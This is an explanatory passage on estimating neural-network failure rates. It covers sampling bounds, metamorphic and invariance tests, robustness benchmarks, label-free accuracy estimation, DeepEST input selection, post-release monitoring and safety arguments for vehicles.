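A team can avoid dividing up the input space by drawing inputs at random from real use and labelling them. If the failure rate is λ, the probability of no failures on n independent inputs is (1 − λ)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for λ gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect result:

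λ = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If a network has no failures on 300 inputs, its failure rate is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. Showing a rate below 0.1% takes 3,000 inputs without a failure, and below 0.01% takes 30,000. A single failure in n inputs raises the bound from about 3/n to about 4.7/n. The formula is the same whether each input is a pair of numbers or a high-resolution photograph, since it depends only on how the team draws the inputs.

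Follow-up inputs don't each add one to n. Suppose a tester makes 30 altered copies of each of 100 photographs, and the network labels all 3,000 copies correctly. For 3,000 independent inputs, the formula would give a bound of 0.1% on the failure rate. But copies of one photograph tend to pass or fail together, and if they always do, the tester has only 100 independent results and a bound of 3%.

When estimating a failure rate from such groups, a standard correction for the sample size is

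n_effective = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where m is the number of copies per photograph and ρ is the correlation between results for copies of the same photograph. With m = 30 and ρ = 0.5, the 3,000 copies are worth about 194 independent photographs.

Correcting the sample size doesn't make the copies representative. If half of them contain fog and only 1% of real photographs do, the tester still has to reweight the results. Paraphrases may also be unrepresentative. *Brittlebench* (2026) suggests that a language model may make questions easier when it rewrites them, because it standardises the language or uses wording that suits models. The rewritten questions would then be easier than the ones real users type.

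### Invariance as a predictor of accuracy

Metamorphic tests might still predict which networks will be most accurate in use, even if they can't give a failure rate. Deng, Gould and Zheng (2022), in *On the Strong Correlation Between Model Invariance and Generalization*, tested this on 150 image classifiers. They rotated each image by 90, 180 and 270 degrees, or removed its colour, and calculated a score called effective invariance:

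EI = √(p · p′) if the two labels match, and 0 otherwise.

Here p is the network's confidence in its label for the original image, and p′ is its confidence in its label for the altered one. If a network labels both versions "goldfinch" with confidences of 0.9 and 0.4, the score is √0.36 = 0.6. The network's score is the average over all the images, and calculating it doesn't require the correct labels.

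The researchers compared the networks' scores with their accuracy on each of eight test sets, including the standard ImageNet photographs, sketches, artworks and blurred photographs. For rotation, the correlations they list for four of the sets range from 0.910 to 0.929. For each of the three networks in the main experiment, the network's scores and accuracy across many altered versions of ImageNet also had a correlation above 0.93.

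On the unusual test sets, a measure that included confidence tracked accuracy more closely than an ordinary violation rate, which only checks whether the labels match. The distance between the two lists of probabilities worked well as a measure on standard photographs but had almost no consistent relationship with accuracy on the harder sets.

The 150 networks ranged from old designs to much larger recent ones, and this wide range makes a high correlation easier to get. Deng and colleagues warn that a network designed to ignore rotation may not follow the pattern. It could score high on rotation without being especially accurate. Their test sets also don't cover differences between photographs from different parts of the world.

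### Robustness beyond ordinary accuracy

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) reports a less encouraging result from 204 classifiers. It compares synthetic changes, such as added noise or simulated fog, with natural shifts, in which the new photographs are unaltered but come from a different source.

They give an example of why accuracy on the new photographs is a poor measure of robustness. One network's accuracy falls from 80% to 75%, and another's falls from 90% to 76%. The second is more accurate on the new photographs, but only because it started much higher. To remove this advantage, they define effective robustness as

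ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)),

where acc₁ is accuracy on the ordinary test set and acc₂ is accuracy on the new one. The function β gives the accuracy on the new set that is typical of standard networks with the same ordinary accuracy. If such networks usually score 72% on the new set and this one scores 75%, its effective robustness is 3 percentage points.

The researchers then looked at the non-standard networks, many of which were specially trained to be robust. They compared effective robustness to synthetic changes with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, a set of new photographs collected in much the same way as ImageNet. The correlation was only 0.24 for noise, blur, weather and similar changes, and −0.05 for adversarial attacks.

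Networks trained to resist adversarial attacks showed effective robustness on near-identical video frames, averaging 6.7 percentage points on one set of videos. But among networks of one common design, those with this training were on average 8.5 points less accurate on the difficult frames than those without it, and their effective robustness was high because their ordinary accuracy was low.

### Why both results can be true

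An invented example with four networks shows how the two findings fit together. The last column gives the share of images whose label stays the same after a script adds synthetic rain.

| Network | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy in real rain | Same label in synthetic rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 51% | 59% |
| B | 70% | 59% | 73% |
| C | 80% | 69% | 77% |
| D | 90% | 81% | 91% |

The synthetic test separates weak networks from strong ones, which ordinary accuracy already does, but it wouldn't help a team choose between two networks with the same ordinary accuracy. The last two columns, which show accuracy in the synthetic test and in real rain, have a correlation of 0.98 because both closely follow ordinary accuracy. Accuracy in real rain is about 10 points below ordinary accuracy for every network, with departures from that pattern of +1, −1, −1 and +1 points. In the synthetic test,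 the departures from ordinary accuracy are −1, +3, −3 and +1 points, and the correlation between the two sets of departures is exactly 0.

The two studies also tested different images. Deng and colleagues rotated the sketches, artworks and other unusual images directly, so their score reflected how a network handled those images. Taori and colleagues applied synthetic changes to ordinary ImageNet photographs and tested whether the results carried over to new photographs. A team that has unlabelled photographs from the place where it will use a network should therefore run its metamorphic tests on those as well as on its existing test set.

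Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, found average correlations of about 0.65 to 0.75 between robustness to synthetic corruptions and robustness to natural shifts. They measured robustness by how far accuracy fell, without subtracting the fall that ordinary accuracy would predict. They say the networks they compared had similar ordinary accuracy, but these ranged from a small network to a very large one trained on extra data, so differences in ordinary accuracy may have raised the correlations.

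They also found that more varied sets of synthetic changes correlated better with natural robustness. They sorted 40 changes into six groups, such as blurs, spatial changes and colour distortions. Sets of six changes from only two groups had an average correlation of 0.668 with natural robustness, compared with 0.716 for sets with one change from each group. A tester who already has three kinds of blur would probably learn more from adding a colour change than a fourth blur.

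### Tests from 2025 and 2026

In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested networks that label every pixel in a street scene as road, car, pedestrian and so on. They compared the networks' scores on digitally altered photographs with their scores on real photographs taken in bad conditions.

| Synthetic change | Real condition | Correlation |
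|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 changes | All conditions | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that synthetic changes are a reliable stand-in for real ones on average, though not for every condition. That average won't help a team worried about fog, because synthetic frost predicted performance in real fog much better than synthetic fog did. A realistic appearance isn't a dependable guide either, since the synthetic snow worked well even though it looked different from real snow to a person. The comparison uses raw scores, so some of the correlation may only show that better networks do better everywhere, as in the rain example.

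*CNS-Bench* (2025) reports that the ranking of networks can also change with the strength of a single alteration, such as reduced contrast, and that one average score hides this.

*What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) compares image networks trained in different ways and finds that they rank differently on synthetic changes than on natural shifts. This is weak evidence, because two of the training methods have only one network each in the synthetic test.

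Paraphrases provide a similar test for language models. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, tested 34 models on about 53,000 multiple-choice questions, with five paraphrases of each. The models' ranking changed little after paraphrasing, but their accuracy fell significantly. A team could therefore use the original questions to choose a model and still overestimate how often it will be right. Individual answers can also change even when overall accuracy is stable. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) found that they vary significantly between paraphrases.

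The accuracy figures from Lunardi and colleagues also show how a model could be consistent without being accurate. Six of the models each have almost the same score on all six sets of questions, averaging 24% with four options to choose from. A model that always picked the same option, like the classifier that labels every photograph "dog", would be perfectly consistent and would get scores like these, which are no better than guessing.

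### Other signals that need no labels

*Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (Deng, Tu and colleagues, 2025) compares 12 ways to estimate accuracy on unlabelled images. Some of its researchers also worked on the invariance study, but invariance is not among the 12, so the comparison doesn't show whether metamorphic tests would add anything.

The best measures combined confidence with dispersity, which is how evenly a network spreads its predictions over the categories. Dispersity helps to detect the all-dogs classifier, which may be very confident but uses only one label. However, a good classifier will also have low dispersity if 95% of its users' photographs show cats. The combined measures worked well enough when the imbalance between categories was moderate but could perform poorly when it was severe.

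Like Aries, all 12 measures rely mainly on the outputs of the network under test. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) argues that estimates based on these outputs become less reliable when the data change, because the network's predictions become biased. It proposes also using a second, more general model.

### Labelling the most informative operational inputs

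A team that can label a few hundred inputs can estimate the failure rate directly. But an accurate network makes few mistakes in a random sample, so most of the labels won't help developers find faults to fix.

Suppose a team has 10,000 unlabelled photographs from real use. The network is confident about 9,000 of them and gets 1% of those wrong. It is unsure about the other 1,000 and gets 30% of those wrong, so the true failure rate is 3.9%. A random sample of 200 would contain about eight mistakes. Labelling 100 photographs from each group would reveal about 31 mistakes, and weighting each group's error rate by the group's size would still give 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 30% = 3.9% on average.

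DeepEST, a tool described by Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2021), in *Operation is the hardest teacher*, uses a more flexible version of this idea. The tool picks one input at a time for a person to label. It usually favours inputs that look likely to fail, judged by low confidence, distance from the training data or both. About a fifth of the time it picks at random, in case those signals are misleading. After each pick, it estimates the failure rate as

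z = (1/N)(F + y/q),

where N is the number of available inputs and F is the number of failures found before this pick. The value y is 1 if the new input fails and 0 otherwise, and q is the probability with which the tool picked it. A failure picked with a probability of 1 in 500 therefore counts as 500 failures, to make up for similar inputs that the tool was unlikely to pick. The final estimate is the average over all the picks.

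Guerriero and colleagues tested DeepEST on five networks, using ordinary test sets of 10,000 images to represent operational data. They labelled 200 images at a time and repeated each trial 30 times. In the table, relative precision is the average squared error of random sampling divided by DeepEST's, so a value above 1 means DeepEST did better.

| Network and images | Mistakes found: random | Mistakes found: confidence | Mistakes found: both signals | Relative precision: confidence | Relative precision: both signals |
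|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNet5, digits | 1.9 | 44.6 | 11.9 | 0.81 | 7.9 |
| LeNet-5, digits | 2.8 | 65.1 | 24.1 | 0.63 | 16.8 |
| ConvNet12, 10 kinds of object | 37.9 | 106.1 | 70.8 | 0.63 | 2.8 |
| VGG16, 10 kinds of object | 12.6 | 85.0 | 24.9 | 0.14 | 0.51 |
| VGG16, 100 kinds of object | 57.3 | 131.2 | 108.7 | 0.30 | 0.69 |

Using confidence alone found the most mistakes but gave a less precise estimate than random sampling for all five networks. In the worst case, its 200 labels gave an estimate only about as precise as 28 random labels would. Using both signals found fewer mistakes but improved the estimate for three of the five networks. A team should therefore decide whether it mainly wants to find mistakes to fix or to report a failure rate.

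A small random sample can also mislead when the network is very accurate, because it often contains no failures. For ConvNet5, which is right 99.05% of the time, 18 of 30 small random samples contained no failures and gave an estimated accuracy of 100%. A sample of 50 would contain no failures about 62% of the time. The team can avoid reading too much into such a result by using the 3/n rule, which puts the upper bound on the failure rate at about 6% when a sample of 50 has no failures.

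DeepEST could also use violations to select inputs, favouring those whose predicted labels change after a harmless alteration. Guerriero and colleagues did not try this.

A team can also combine automatic checks with human labels. Suppose people label 500 random inputs and find that the network fails on 4%. An automatic checker flags 7% of the same inputs but only 6% of a much larger unlabelled set. The sample seems to contain slightly too many difficult inputs, so the team could lower its estimate to 4% − (7% − 6%) = 3%. *No Free Lunch* (2025) analyses a version of this method that also estimates how large the correction should be. For normally distributed data, the correction helps only if the checker's results are correlated with the true labels and the labelled sample is large enough. Without any correlation, the estimate is always less precise than one from the human labels alone.

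### Monitoring accuracy after release

DNN-OS is a tool that judges a network's outputs without human labels. It checks them against patterns learned from the training data and the network, and against rules about the setting, such as that a car at the speed limit shouldn't accelerate. In *Iterative Assessment and Improvement of DNN Operational Accuracy*, Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2023) use it to decide when to get human labels. If the estimated accuracy drops too far, the development team uses DeepEST to choose inputs for labelling, then retrains the network with them.

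The researchers tried this on a digit classifier with an accuracy of about 86%. They imagined users entering digits on three forms, one for 0, 3, 6, 8 and 9, one for 1, 4 and 7, and one for 2 and 5. After three rounds, they swapped the meanings of 2 and 7, and accuracy fell to 70%. SelfChecker, a tool that uses only the network and its training data, still estimated the accuracy at 87%. DNN-OS estimated it at 68%, which triggered labelling. Three rounds of labelling and retraining raised accuracy to 89%.

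This result depended on 2 and 7 belonging on different forms, so that a swapped digit produced an output its form didn't allow. Swapping 1 and 7 wouldn't have broken that rule, because they share a form. Metamorphic tests would have missed either swap, because changing the meaning of a digit doesn't change the network's outputs.

Automatic checks can also be biased when conditions haven't changed. In Guerriero's earlier experiment, checking a network with a set of rules similar to those of DNN-OS gave an estimated accuracy of about 92%, when the true accuracy was about 96%. Comparing the network's outputs with a majority vote of three networks gave about 98.5%, because the vote missed some of the network's mistakes. An estimate that is too low is usually safer, but a team still needs some human labels to find out which way its checker is biased.

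### From single images to driving

Even an exact failure rate for images isn't enough to work out how often a car will make a dangerous mistake. Suppose a classifier misreads road signs in 1% of video frames. It might misread one sign in 100 in every frame where that sign appears, or it might misread every sign, but only in one frame out of 100. A car that combines its readings over many frames would easily handle the second case but fail in the first. To tell the cases apart, a tester has to count failures per sign instead of per frame.

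Steering raises a similar problem. A 20-degree error in a single frame may last a thirtieth of a second before the next frame corrects it, while a one-degree error in the same direction in every frame can slowly take the car out of its lane. With the tolerance of almost 14 degrees that DeepTest used for one of its networks, a metamorphic test would report the first error and miss the second.

Simulation can show what happens after an error, because each movement changes what the camera records next. In simulated robot trials, Valle and colleagues found only a weak association between metamorphic violations and failed tasks. They compared whole paths, so tests on separate images could be even worse at predicting what a vehicle will do.

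### Test evidence in a safety argument

A safety argument, or assurance case, sets out why a system is safe enough to use. It breaks a claim about the whole system into smaller claims, each with supporting evidence. Dong and colleagues describe how to do this for vehicles and robots with learned components. The team lists possible hazards and traces the combinations of faults that could cause each one. It chooses an acceptable level of risk, such as being at least as safe as a human operator, and works out how often each component may fail.

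Suppose a car hits an obstacle only if both its camera and its lidar, a laser sensor, miss it. If the acceptable risk is 1 in 100,000 and the lidar misses 1 obstacle in 1,000, the camera can miss at most 1 in 100. About 300 independent, labelled encounters from real use, with no misses by the camera, could support the claim that it meets this limit.

This calculation assumes that the two sensors fail independently, but bad weather can make both fail more often. Suppose the camera misses obstacles at the rates in the weather example, and the lidar misses 0.1% in clear weather and rain but 5% in snow. With the expected mix of weather, the camera misses 1.75% overall and the lidar 0.149%. Multiplying these rates gives a risk of about 1 in 38,000 that both sensors miss an obstacle. Calculating the risk for each kind of weather and then averaging over the same mix gives about 1 in 4,700, because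 both sensors are at their worst in snow.

Metamorphic tests can disprove a claimed failure rate but can't establish it. If 4% of pairs drawn from real use show genuine violations, the average error rate across all the sampled pairs is at least 2%, which contradicts a claim of 1%. If there are no violations, the network might still be making the same mistakes on both inputs in a pair. Mutation testing supports a different claim, that the test set is good at exposing faults. A method such as TEASMA can quantify this as the share of known kinds of mistake that the test set exposes, which is not a failure rate.

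Dong and colleagues wrote in 2022 that industry standards supported operational testing for conventional software, but that systems with learned components lacked validated standards. A team using a learned component therefore has to provide its own justification for each step of its estimate, including how it obtained the operational profile.

They also recommend monitoring the quantities used in the estimate after release. In the weather example, suppose the team has promised a failure rate below 2%. Each percentage point of photographs that changes from clear weather to snow adds 0.39 percentage points to the failure rate. The failure rate will therefore exceed 2% once snow makes up more than about 1.6% of photographs, up from the expected 1%, even if the share of rain stays the same.
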